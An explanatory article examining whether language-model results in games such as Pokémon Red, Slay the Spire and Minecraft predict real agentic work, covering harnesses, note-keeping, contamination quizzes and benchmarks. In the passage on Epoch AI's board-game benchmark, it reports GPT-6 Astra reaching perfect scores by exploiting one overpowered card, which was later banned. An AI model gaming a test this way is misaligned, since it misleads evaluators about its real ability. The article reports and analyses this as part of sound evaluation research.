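# Do video game results show how well AI agents handle real work?

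## How language models play video games, and what the results are used to claim

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most current models also accept images. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI first offered these models as chatbots and now also run them as agents, which act repeatedly in an environment towards a goal and see the result of each action. The environment may be a collection of code, a web browser or an office computer. Since 2025 it has often been a video game, especially Pokémon Red or its near-twin Pokémon Blue, two Nintendo games from the 1990s for the hand-held Game Boy.

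The player of these games walks a character through towns, caves and mazes, catches creatures and sends them into turn-based battles. Eight bosses, the gym leaders, each hand over a badge when they lose. The story ends when the player beats four expert trainers, the Elite Four, and then the champion. A person needs about 26 hours for it, according to the figure that PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* takes from the website How Long to Beat. Another game that developers cite is Slay the Spire, in which the player fights up through a tower with a deck of cards that grows along the way. It is a roguelike: the levels change at random, and a loss ends the run and sends the player back to the beginning. (A run is one attempt at a game from a fixed start to a win, a loss or a cut-off.)

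Researchers tested AI on games long before language models became popular. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a recent benchmark built on video games, traces this earlier work back through StarCraft II and Go to Atari. The famous systems of that period each learned one game by training intensively on it. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (2025) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had no such training on Pokémon Red, but could already name the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them. Such information comes from pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, which uses very large collections of text that include game guides. Sceptics speak of contamination, which means that a model's training data contains the answers to a test.

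### One step of play

To let a language model play a video game, a developer has to write software, called a harness, that connects the model to the game. The harness supplies the model's observations, tools, memory and instructions.

A step begins when the harness takes a screenshot from the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. Many harnesses also read the game state, the exact data the game holds in memory, such as the character's position and the map tiles around it. David Hershey, the Anthropic engineer behind the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon, published a starter harness that works this way. Its documentation, quoted in qingze's blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, describes a simple loop that captures the screen, reads the game state, and sends both to Claude.

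The model then writes out some reasoning. Engadget describes a step in which Claude wrote that it had met a wild Zubat, a bat-like creature, on its way to map position (24,24), and that its strategy was to flee such fights and save its resources. Claude then pressed one button. The harness passed the press to the emulator, the game advanced, and the loop started again with a new screenshot.

The model receives only screenshots, with no sound and no view of the character's movement between them. If the character hits a tree, the model has to infer from his unchanged position that the move failed. It can record useful information, such as a dead end or the location of a locked door, in notes that the harness includes in its input at later steps.

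Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, write the same loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent receives a picture *oₜ* and a text map *mₜ* of the tiles in view, and picks an action *aₜ* from a fixed set of button inputs. The choice depends on *oₜ*, on *mₜ* and on what has happened so far, all of which reaches the model through the harness *Hₜ*. They divide the harness into four parts:

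- the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions
- sub-agents, which are extra calls to a model for special jobs such as battles
- skills, which are reusable routines such as a pathfinder
- memory

A minimal harness strips most of this away and gives the model little beyond screenshots, buttons and a place for notes. (The barest version in *Continual Harness* is slightly different: it includes the text map and has no notes.)

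The number of button presses in a "step" can vary, because some harnesses let the model queue several in a single turn. A model that queues ten presses at a time will take far fewer steps than one that checks the screen after every press, even if both follow the same route.

### Why the model has to keep notes

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the harness must resend everything relevant at each step. This text must fit in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

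Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model on Anthropic's stream in early 2025, accepted 200,000 tokens of input, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took 35,000 actions to get through a small part of Pokémon Red. If all of those actions had to fit in the input at once, each would get fewer than six tokens. The remark about the Zubat would take several times that many, even without a screenshot.

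A larger context window does not ensure that an agent uses a long history well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could accept more than a million tokens. But Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model, that when the history of a Pokémon run grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Google calls the observation anecdotal.

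Harnesses use compaction, which replaces a long interaction history with a summary so that the model can continue within its context window. Gemini's harness did this about every 100 actions, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*. The model loses any information that isn't in the summary or the notes until it appears on the screen again. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues found that even the opening stretch of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, takes thousands of steps and millions of tokens. The agent has to keep to one plan across all those summaries.

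So how well a model plays depends a good deal on how well it takes notes. Engadget reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet once deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon, an early cave, because it wrongly believed it had got through. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, left behind something it would need to move boulders near the end of the game. When it finally had to go back, it used its stored notes to get there quickly, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a detailed account posted on the forum LessWrong by two followers of the stream.

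### The record

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. On the public stream, it stalled without finishing the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 813 hours, while the independent developer Joel Zhang was still altering the harness. Google reports that it completed the game again in 406.5 hours, with no changes to the harness during the run. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Red in August 2025 in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the earlier o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Claude did not finish Red until May 2026, with the model Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has since shown Claude Fable 5 completing the remake FireRed from screenshots alone. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because some are in hours and others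 in steps, and the harnesses differed widely.

### Three uses of a game result

When Anthropic announced the three badges, it said it expected the abilities behind them to have "a real-world impact far beyond playing games". On its launch page for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic supports a claim about long-running tasks with a result from Slay the Spire. Access to a file for notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. That ratio compares the models' gains from notes and can't alone show how well either one plays. Google points to Gemini's pursuit of distant goals through real and imagined setbacks.

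These companies want to demonstrate real-world agentic capability, the ability to complete long tasks with little supervision. The comparison makes some sense. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Mint republished, that ordinary benchmarks grade single answers to single questions. Pokémon tracks decisions and progress over a long period, which he considers closer to what users now ask of AI.

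But a game result can serve as evidence for quite different conclusions, and these need different amounts of support.

One success is enough to show that something is possible. Before May 2025, a reasonable person could doubt that a language model would ever pursue a goal through hundreds of hours of play. Gemini removed that doubt by finishing the game, even though it took 813 hours and a person takes 26. Gemini played with a harness, so the result shows what the model and harness can do together. A failed run doesn't show that something is impossible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stalled run shows only that one model failed in one set-up, and the same model might have got further with a different harness.

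Video game results are also used to rank models, which requires the models to play under the same conditions. Anthropic's February 2025 Pokémon chart compared several of its own models, and the oldest, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, never left the house where the game begins. A gap that wide is hard to explain by differences in conditions. Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. When Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google's AI Studio, publicised Gemini's lead over Claude, he added a caveat about the harness, and *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, another LessWrong post, shows how much more text and map detail Gemini received before each action. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro's finish in 173 hours cannot be meaningfully compared with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four. To make models comparable, they ran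 five of them through the opening of Pokémon Emerald with one shared harness and a fixed list of milestones.

Ranking models by whether they finished the game can also exaggerate the differences between them. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then was stuck on its boulder puzzles for months. Opus 4.7 solved them, but the LessWrong account *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* says 4.7 was not a big leap in intelligence over 4.6 and got past this final obstacle through an accumulation of small improvements.

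An employer can use a Pokémon score to judge whether an agent can run a month-long software project only if the score has predictive validity, which is the degree to which a test score forecasts performance on the tasks one cares about. A game can look much like work and still forecast it badly. The direct way to measure predictive validity is to test many models on both the game and the work and see how closely the results agree. If the models that do best in the game also do best at the work, the game is a useful test even if it doesn't resemble anyone's job.

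Karten, Grigsby and colleagues compared 16 models' scores on 49 standard benchmarks with their results in Pokémon battles against other models. Models that do well on one standard benchmark mostly do well on the others, and two underlying factors account for 91% of the variation in those scores but only 27% of the variation in battle results. The rank correlation between battle results and a standard benchmark averaged 0.45 in absolute value (0 means no relation between the two rankings, 1 a perfect one), and the highest was 0.77.

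They take this as a sign that battling measures abilities that the usual tests miss. That may well be true, but the results would look much the same if battling measured a skill that matters only in Pokémon, and we would need data on actual work to know which explanation is right. Sixteen models is also a small sample, and the best of 49 correlations will look strong partly by luck. A battle lasts about 20 to 100 turns and reaches the model as structured text, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would handle an adventure of tens of thousands of steps.

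Hershey told Engadget that he built the project to see how Claude performs when it has to work for a very long time, which is what Anthropic's customers want from an agent. In the same interview, he doubted how useful the game would stay as a benchmark, since a tiny set of added skills might be enough to beat it. By January 2026, in the article that Mint carried, he was recommending Pokémon as a great way to evaluate a model quantitatively. He also said that building the harness had taught him things he passes on to customers, a benefit that does not depend on the score predicting anything.

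An objection to a game result can undermine one of these uses without affecting the others. Suppose a critic shows that a pathfinding tool did most of the navigation in a run. The run still shows that the model and tool together can finish the game, but it no longer supports ranking the model against one that played without the tool. The forecast now depends on whether the workplace offers equally good tools. If the critic instead objects that the developer reported only one run, that run still shows that finishing the game is possible, but it gives almost no support to a ranking based on a narrow gap.

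A forecast based on game scores would be too optimistic about unfamiliar work if a model had memorised walkthroughs, though the ranking of models could still hold if they had all trained on the same guides. A model that plans well but cannot make out a Game Boy screen will do worse at Pokémon than at a job it receives as text, so a forecast from its game score would be too low.

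## Three views: games overstate ability, understate it, or measure something useful

Some critics think game results overstate the ability of language models, and others think they understate it. A third group accepts parts of both criticisms but still finds long games worth studying. These views are partly compatible, and several people in the debate hold more than one.

### Games overstate ability

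Fans have been writing guides to Pokémon Red since it came out in 1996. Sceptics argue that if a model took in these guides during pretraining, it deserves as little credit for exploring as a person who finished the game with a walkthrough open. The same worry applies to Slay the Spire. In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) grant that models know a lot about this game, which is nearly a decade old, and that this could affect their scores.

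Sceptics also say that the rules of Pokémon penalise failure only lightly. A player who loses a battle restarts at a healing centre and keeps every badge, so a weak agent may finish the game by retrying. Losses in Minecraft can last much longer. When Vals AI had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play it for 141 hours, Astra got further than any other AI system had. It then put its best items in a chest, and an exploding enemy destroyed the chest and the bed that set where the character would restart. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra spent the next several hours doing almost nothing but farming potatoes.

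Developers also keep adjusting the harness. GamesRadar+'s *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* reported that Gemini halved its time in Pokémon Blue after the stream's developer made some tweaks. Mint suggested that the harnesses may have contributed more to GPT's and Gemini's wins than the models did. The harness can have a large effect. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to its provider and 62.7% with the standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

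Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues argue that language models succeed at famous games because of elaborate software written for each game, and that performance drops sharply without it. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they also say language models play surprisingly badly at games they don't know, probably because the models learned from text and not from sequences of game states and actions. A new video game is a controlled, simplified environment, so a model that can't handle one will probably not cope with the real world either.

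Even Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 score is some evidence against the claim that models fail at whatever is new to them. But the test's organisers warn that closed puzzles leave out much of what makes the real world complicated.

Finally, people mostly announce successes. In an interview for MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), David Hershey said he had considered starting a public stream with the October 2024 Claude model, but it didn't get very far and the show would have lasted about 12 hours. He went ahead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could beat gym leaders. Anthropic's published chart did include weaker models, but the stream began with the first one that did fairly well, which was a reasonable choice for entertaining viewers.

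Hobbyists also choose which results to publish. In September 2026, an enthusiast who posts as CozyBlaze published a video of Astra completing the 3D puzzle game Portal (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). If ten others had watched their agents get stuck in other games, few would have made a video about it.

### Games understate ability

Togelius has also pointed out something odd: language models can write a playable game from a single prompt, but they can't play one. After he updated a seven-year-old benchmark for game-playing AI to include language models, his verdict was "They absolutely suck. All of them", according to NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

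The models' poor play can count against games as a measure of ability as much as against the models. Anyone who judged those models by their play would have wrongly expected them to program poorly. A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a post on LessWrong, drew a similar contrast between Opus 4.5's play and its performance in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Togelius and his colleagues explain this by describing programming as a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from debugging and testing. Developers have also trained models on it extensively. They add that models remain limited outside such well-structured work. Still, if an employer's tasks are more like programming than like finding the way out of a cave in Pokémon, a forecast based on the game would be too low.

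Much of the trouble language models have with games comes from reading the screen, and a model with a sound plan will still fail if it can't find the door. A model first has to work out "What do these pixels mean?", as Togelius put it in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*. Hershey told Ars Technica that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all". Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*, which repeats the remark, adds that Claude did very well with the text-based parts of the game, including the battles. Vision had improved in Opus 4.5, but *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* still called it a real problem.

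Developers also hold back help they could easily give. Hershey could have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, but he told Engadget that this would only have tested whether Claude can follow instructions, and he already knew it could. He wanted Claude to play with as little preparation and guidance as possible, and over time he removed a lot of complexity from his harness. This makes sense for testing what the model can do alone, but a company that puts an agent to work will give it instructions, documents, software tools and a colleague who steps in when it gets stuck.

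In *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, a tester describes giving a model a way to label places on its map so that it would remember which buildings it had already seen. The model used the feature only after "aggressive coaching" in the system prompt, and the tester asked readers whether such coaching was "fair". An employer would simply add the instruction without worrying about whether it was fair.

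### Long games are informative

Hershey started playing Pokémon with Claude in June 2024. His customers at Anthropic were building agents and he wanted to practise building them himself, so he picked the project he thought would be most fun. The project turned into a way to compare models.

In the interview with MLOps Community, he said that most tests of language models consist of a prompt, a response and a grade, and gave MMLU and GPQA, two large sets of exam-style questions, as examples. Very few tests measure whether a model can take in new information, try something else and make progress, because long work is hard to grade. After a model has worked for ten hours, someone has to judge how good that work was. In Pokémon, anyone can see whether the model has beaten a gym leader in that time.

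So a badge is an easy way to grade a long stretch of work, and Anthropic came to use the game internally to test how long a model stays coherent. Claude took 16,884 actions in about the first three days of the public stream, and the harness summarised the recent history after every 30. Claude therefore had to keep track of its goal through more than 500 summaries.

Because Claude had no special training on Pokémon, Hershey could also watch it explore an environment for the first time. Sceptics would reply that Claude had read about that environment. Hershey told Mint that Pokémon is much less constrained than Pong and some other games that researchers used in the past.

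His colleague Dianne Na Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, said ordinary benchmarks are like the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which doesn't tell you how smart someone is. She told The Information, in *Anthropic's Secret Trick for Measuring Claude*, that multiple-choice questions can't show how well a model pursues a goal.

Hershey and Penn work for the company that sells Claude, but Graham Neubig, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who does not work there, draws the same contrast between single questions and a long game. In Pokémon, for example, a player has to choose between training the creatures on the team and catching new ones. A single-question test could grade whether that choice is sensible. In the game, the model has to keep playing with the resulting team, and a weak team will cause trouble many hours later.

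A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* gives a more everyday reason. When a model succeeds at a task, it's hard to tell whether the task was difficult, and people tend to judge the difficulty by how clever they already think the model is. Someone who played Pokémon as a child knows from experience which parts are hard. The reader admits that this evidence lacks the "niceties of statistical power" but still considers it useful.

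Togelius thinks highly of games as tests, though he is scornful of how the models play them. In Mobile Dev Memo's *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)*, he draws on a theory popularised by the game designer Raph Koster that people enjoy games because they learn as they play. Players learn a good game's rules by playing it, and the challenge grows as they improve. A researcher can therefore watch whether an AI player learns in the same way. Togelius and his colleagues add that games collectively require spatial reasoning, long-term planning, social intuition and trial and error. They would set a demanding standard, under which an AI should learn a game it has never encountered in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. They want to test this on a large and changing collection of games rather than one famous title.

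Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* calls games "excellent tests" of long-term planning and reasoning. It describes a platform Google set up that ranks models by having every pair play more than a hundred matches. That many matches would not be feasible with games that take 400 hours each.

EBR-bench, one of several game benchmarks built by Epoch AI, uses the board game Earthborne Rangers to test whether a model can learn from experience. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) argues that figuring out a game from scratch is similar to figuring out a new job, so a model that improves with practice might also learn at work. Whether models can learn this way also matters for safety because, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out, tests before release can't show everything models will later be able to do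 if they can learn on the fly.

Each model plays the same part of the game 10 or 30 times. It can take notes, and it is told that only the last fifth of its attempts count. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported very little sign that any model had improved with practice. According to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou, GPT-6 Astra was getting perfect scores in more than half of its attempts by October. But it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

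SpireClimb, Epoch AI's benchmark for Slay the Spire, tests whether a model can work through a huge tree of decisions, click the right things on a screen and keep going for long stretches without help. The best models now win over 90% of their runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart write in a newsletter that a model that does well "may be better positioned to take on computer-based work". The same newsletter reports that Epoch AI also tried six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, and that none could reliably meet its standards.

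### Several views at once

Hershey holds more than one view. He uses Pokémon to see how Claude handles long tasks, he blames poor vision for many of its failures, and he has doubted that the game will stay useful as a benchmark. CozyBlaze warned that the Portal run shouldn't count as a benchmark, but also saw it as an early sign of a single agent that could play all kinds of games.

Epoch AI prefers obscure games because models may have memorised the famous ones, and text-based games because many models are weak at images. In another of its benchmarks, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), it keeps the game's name secret, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model for that game.

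A developer who tries to fix one bias can introduce another. Claude had trouble judging where its character was relative to its destination, so Hershey added a tool that lets Claude point to a spot on the screen and then walks the character there. With the tool, Claude is less likely to fail at a good plan because of poor vision, but a sceptic has more reason to credit the harness for Claude's progress. Running the same model with and without the tool would show how much the tool contributes.

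Most of the objections in the table below cast doubt on using game results to rank models or to predict how an agent will do at work. Even if those objections are right, a game result can still prove that something is possible.

| Objection | Direction of bias | Use it threatens | Finding that would confirm it | Finding that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised the game | Overstates | Forecast; ranking, if some models know the game better than others | Scores fall sharply in a new or fan-made game of similar difficulty | Scores hold up in such a game |
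| Forgiving rules let a weak agent win | Overstates | Forecast | A very weak agent also finishes, given enough time | Agents often win roguelikes, where a loss ends the run |
| The harness does much of the work | Overstates what the model contributes | Ranking; forecast, if the workplace lacks similar tools; proof, if the claim is about the model alone | The same model gets stuck with a minimal harness | The same model finishes with a minimal harness |
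| Developers tune models or harnesses for showcase games | Overstates | Ranking and forecast | Models improve at the showcase game but not at similar games that developers can't prepare for | Models improve about equally at both |
| The model lacks tools that it would have at work | Understates | Forecast | Ordinary work tools raise the score a lot | The same tools make little difference |
| Poor vision hides good planning | Understates | Forecast for work that arrives as text; ranking by planning ability | The model plays far better when it receives the game state as text | The model makes the same planning mistakes with text |
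| A single run proves little | Either way | Ranking and forecast | Repeated runs under the same conditions end very differently | Repeated runs end much alike |
| People announce successes and not failures | Overstates | Ranking and forecast | Unpublished runs turn out to be much worse | Developers fix the number of runs in advance, publish them all, and the result stands |
| Skill at games does not carry over to work | Either way | Forecast | Among models of equal general ability, the better players do no better at real tasks | Among such models, the better players also do better at real tasks |

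## Do models win because they have memorised the game?

In Pokémon Red, thirsty guards block the gates of Saffron City until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city, Celadon. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this errand to show what a model can gain from training on text about a game. When asked how to clear Pokémon Red, GPT-5 could already describe the guards, the roof and the drink.

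A player without a guide must treat the guards' thirst as a clue, remember it while exploring other places, find the vending machine, see the connection and travel back. An agent that does all this has explored, kept useful notes and made a plan, while one that knows the walkthrough only has to fetch the drink and deliver it. Both agents reach Saffron City, so the difference doesn't show up on a chart of milestones.

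A model that learned a walkthrough in pretraining also depends less on its notes. That knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and compaction doesn't change them. If a summary on Claude's public stream had left out the next city, Claude could probably have recalled the name from pretraining. A long run through a famous game can therefore make an agent's memory look better than it is.

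Contamination makes game results overstate how well an agent would handle unfamiliar work. But knowing about a game isn't enough to play it well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could name Pokémon's gym leaders in order and still got stuck when it played the game on a livestream. The best way to measure how much such knowledge helps is to give a model a similar game that it hasn't read about.

### What models know before they start

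Ashok and colleagues built such a comparison from four Pokémon games. Red and Crystal are official games that fans have documented for decades. Brown and Prism are fan-made modifications of Red and Crystal, respectively. They keep the controls, screen layout and most of the rules, but have new regions and stories, and far less information about them is available online.

For each game, the researchers wrote 100 short questions about facts a player needs in order to progress. One question was which item lets the player identify the ghosts in the Pokémon Tower in Pokémon Red (the Silph Scope). They sent each question separately, with only the name of the game, and turned off web search where they could. People graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model got fully right.

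| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100 | 97 | 92 | 60 |
| Crystal (official) | 100 | 93 | 94 | 61 |
| Brown (fan-made) | 29 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Prism (fan-made) | 29 | 16 | 15 | 16 |

The gap is far too large to be chance, and the way the researchers found their questions doesn't explain it. They wrote the Brown questions after playing the game themselves, but took the Prism questions from a walkthrough, as they did for Red and Crystal. The models still did poorly on the Prism questions, even though at least one guide to the game exists. A text probably has to appear many times, in many forms, in the training data before a model can recite it.

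Even the low scores may overstate how much the models had read about the fan-made games. One question about Prism is what the player must collect to light a fireplace, and a model could correctly answer "firewood" without having read anything about the game.

Claude Opus 5 beat Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google, by 34.5 percentage points on quiz questions about the official games, but both scored 12% on the two fan-made games combined. If recall helps an agent play, a contest in Pokémon Red partly measures which model remembers the game better, and would overstate Opus 5's lead in games that neither model knows.

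### The same agent in Red and in Brown

A model can memorise a fact and fail to use it, so Ashok and colleagues also had an agent play. They ran Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash in a harness that gave it no data from the game's memory. The harness supplied a pathfinder, a map that grew as the agent explored, and long-term notes. It also gave the agent the goals that all these games share, which are to get a first Pokémon, win eight badges and become champion.

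On the first frame of Pokémon Red, the agent planned to try walking out of Pallet Town, because this triggers a scene in which Professor Oak appears. Nothing on the screen had mentioned the professor. Within 100 cycles of its loop, the agent had met him, chosen its first Pokémon, beaten its rival and walked to the next city, where a shop clerk gave it a parcel for the professor. It took the parcel back to the laboratory, where its long-term memory failed and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon although it already had one.

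In Brown, the player gets the first Pokémon by walking south to a neighbouring town. The agent left its house, went into other houses and talked to the people inside. It never tried to leave town in its first 100 steps, and then it got stuck in a loop. The contrast was the same between the official Crystal, where the agent soon had a Pokémon, and the fan-made Prism, where it never got one.

Both Red and Brown require the player to leave the starting town. In Red, the agent tried to leave because it knew what would happen. In Brown, it had to work out that it should look beyond the last house, and it failed to leave. Its map was meant to help by listing places with unexplored exits. Ashok and colleagues suspect that this part of the harness was at fault, so the agent might have left town with a different harness.

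The experiment also covers very little of either game. Gemini-3.6-Flash was not one of the strongest models available, and it soon got stuck in Red as well. The researchers seem to base the comparison on one playthrough of each game. They gave the quiz to a related model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but not to the model that played. We still know that pretraining gave this agent a much better start in Red, because the plan it wrote on the first frame could hardly have come from anywhere else. We don't know how a top model would do in Brown, or how large the advantage would be after twenty hours of play.

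(The other half of GameBoyWorlds consists of short tasks that mostly test perception and control.)

### Claude Fable 5 and the parcel

Anthropic said on its launch page that Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, had beaten the whole of Pokémon FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, "with a minimal, vision-only harness". The model received raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or game state. According to the blogger qingze, Anthropic did not publish the harness code, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

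*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a minimal harness that qingze built to check the claim. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. The harness compacted the context every 20 turns. The July 2026 run used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed because that was the copy qingze had. Fable 5 won the first badge on turn 1,785, after $65.40 in fees, and qingze stopped the run at 2,000 turns.

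This was one run by one person, and it covered an eighth of the badges. It does support what Anthropic said about the harness, at least for the start of the game. But when qingze read the model's logs, he found that Fable 5 knew what was coming. On turn 78, just after picking its first Pokémon, it wrote a plan in its notes to beat its rival, go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and take it back to the professor. The game had not yet mentioned the parcel, which the shop clerk handed over on turn 219.

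A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, so a log in which Claude claims to be recalling something is weak evidence that it is. The parcel is better evidence because Claude wrote the exact name of an item it had not yet seen. Claude also wrote "Viridian" 304 times in its notes and reasoning, although the screen showed the name in Chinese characters.

Before the run, qingze had tried to rule this out by telling Claude not to rely on its memorised knowledge of Pokémon and to trust only the screen and its notes. Claude may have obeyed in a sense, since it treated what it remembered as a guess and waited for the screen to confirm it. But a player who guesses right every time hardly needs to explore, so an instruction in the prompt can't make a famous game unfamiliar.

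Knowing the plan didn't make the journey quick, though. Fable 5 delivered the parcel by turn 278 but didn't reach Pewter City, where the first gym is, until turn 1,381. It beat the trainers in Viridian Forest, the maze on the way, by turn 679, but was still there when it caught a Pikachu on turn 1,157. A player who has read a guide knows to go through the forest, but still has to find the way and win the fights.

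Qingze also tried Fable 5 on Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese and with the same harness. The session lasted 763 turns, and restarts sent Claude back to the beginning several times. It never got across Route 29, the first stretch of open country, although it identified the city to head for and worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them. Qingze concludes that how fluently Claude plays depends on how detailed its memory of the game is, and that it remembers FireRed in detail and Crystal only in outline.

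The quiz by Ashok and colleagues casts some doubt on that conclusion. Claude Opus 5, another model from the same company, answered 93 of their 100 questions about Crystal correctly. If Fable 5 knows Crystal about as well, it failed to cross the first route despite knowing most of what a walkthrough contains. The ledges of Route 29 may be hard for a model with poor vision, and a guide that lists towns and errands would help little with them. One bad route in one game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

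### A fan-made game from 2026

In *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), Qingze then gave the same model and harness a game with almost no guides, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, which Spanish-speaking fans had released in January 2026. The player joins the criminals who are the villains of the official games. Qingze again used a Chinese translation, stopped after 2,000 turns and did only one run.

| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
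|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, partway along Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get there | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written per turn | 257 | 461 |
| Times Claude wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations noted | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

By qingze's estimate, Fable 5 got about a third as far in Team Rocket Edition as in FireRed. He also gives a tenfold gap, based on the share of each main story completed. That figure is misleading because Team Rocket Edition is much longer, so an hour of play covers a smaller share of its story.

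The agent still made progress without a guide. It learned the menus, caught Pokémon and lost a fight against another recruit. It then wrote a plan for a rematch, trained and won. It updated its notes about as often as it had in FireRed. Unlike the Gemini agent in Brown, it explored widely.

But Claude had trouble remembering where it had been. On turn 456, it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, one of the game's healing centres, and walked on. More than a thousand turns later, a character sent it on an errand to that building. Claude wrote the errand down, then went back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing which stairs might lead to the town. In FireRed, a model that gets lost can often use what it learned about the town in training. In Team Rocket Edition, Claude had only its notes, which were not good enough.

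The comparison can't show exactly how much the guides helped, because the two games differ in other ways. Qingze admits that the warehouse maze at the start of Team Rocket Edition is much harder than Pallet Town. Claude also had some relevant knowledge, because the designers had reused a warehouse from FireRed and Claude remembered that the original had doors with passwords. Qingze credits the guides with half of Claude's fluency in FireRed, but the two runs don't measure that share.

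He proposes a better test, in which the model plays FireRed with its towns and routes secretly rearranged. The graphics and rules would stay the same, but a memorised route would lead the wrong way. If Claude got through the altered game about as fast as the original, its knowledge of the route could not have mattered much. Each version would need several runs, because a single run can go well or badly by luck.

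False memories can also make a model play worse. When qingze ran a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen, on Crystal, it misidentified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, a place from Red. In such cases, a game result can understate what the model would do without the false memory. For the strongest models in the best-known games, accurate memories probably help much more than false ones hurt.

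### Slay the Spire has no fixed route

No one can write a Pokémon-style walkthrough for Slay the Spire, because the map, the enemies and the cards on offer change from run to run. The right choice on one floor may be wrong in the next run. A guide can explain how each enemy behaves, which cards work well together and when to take risks, but the player still has to apply that advice to situations its author never saw.

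Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb therefore limits what memorisation can do. Models play whole runs at either the base difficulty or the hardest. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, it won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while the other models won almost none. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best human players win 85% of runs at the hardest difficulty. They don't give the number of runs alongside these percentages, so the three-point gap between Sol and Astra is weak evidence that Sol is better.

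Chen (2026) notes in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the leading models could barely beat the game only months earlier. Guides to the game were already plentiful then, so their existence can't explain why newer models win and older ones lost. Newer models may remember the guides better, as GPT-5.6 Sol remembers Pokémon Red better than Gemma does. But remembering general advice would not win 98% of runs unless the model could also apply it.

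To check how much prior knowledge mattered, Epoch AI also had models play Slay the Spire 2, which came out in March 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest setting. This is twice its win rate in the original game, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win about 95% of their runs at that setting.

We can use the human figures to correct roughly for the difference in difficulty by comparing the odds of winning (wins divided by losses). The best players' odds rise from 85/15, or about 5.7, in the original to 95/5, or 19, in the sequel, an increase by a factor of 3.4. Astra's odds rise from 17/83, or about 0.20, to 35/65, or about 0.54, a factor of 2.6. So Astra gained slightly less from the easier setting than the best players did, as we would expect if its knowledge of the original had helped it a little.

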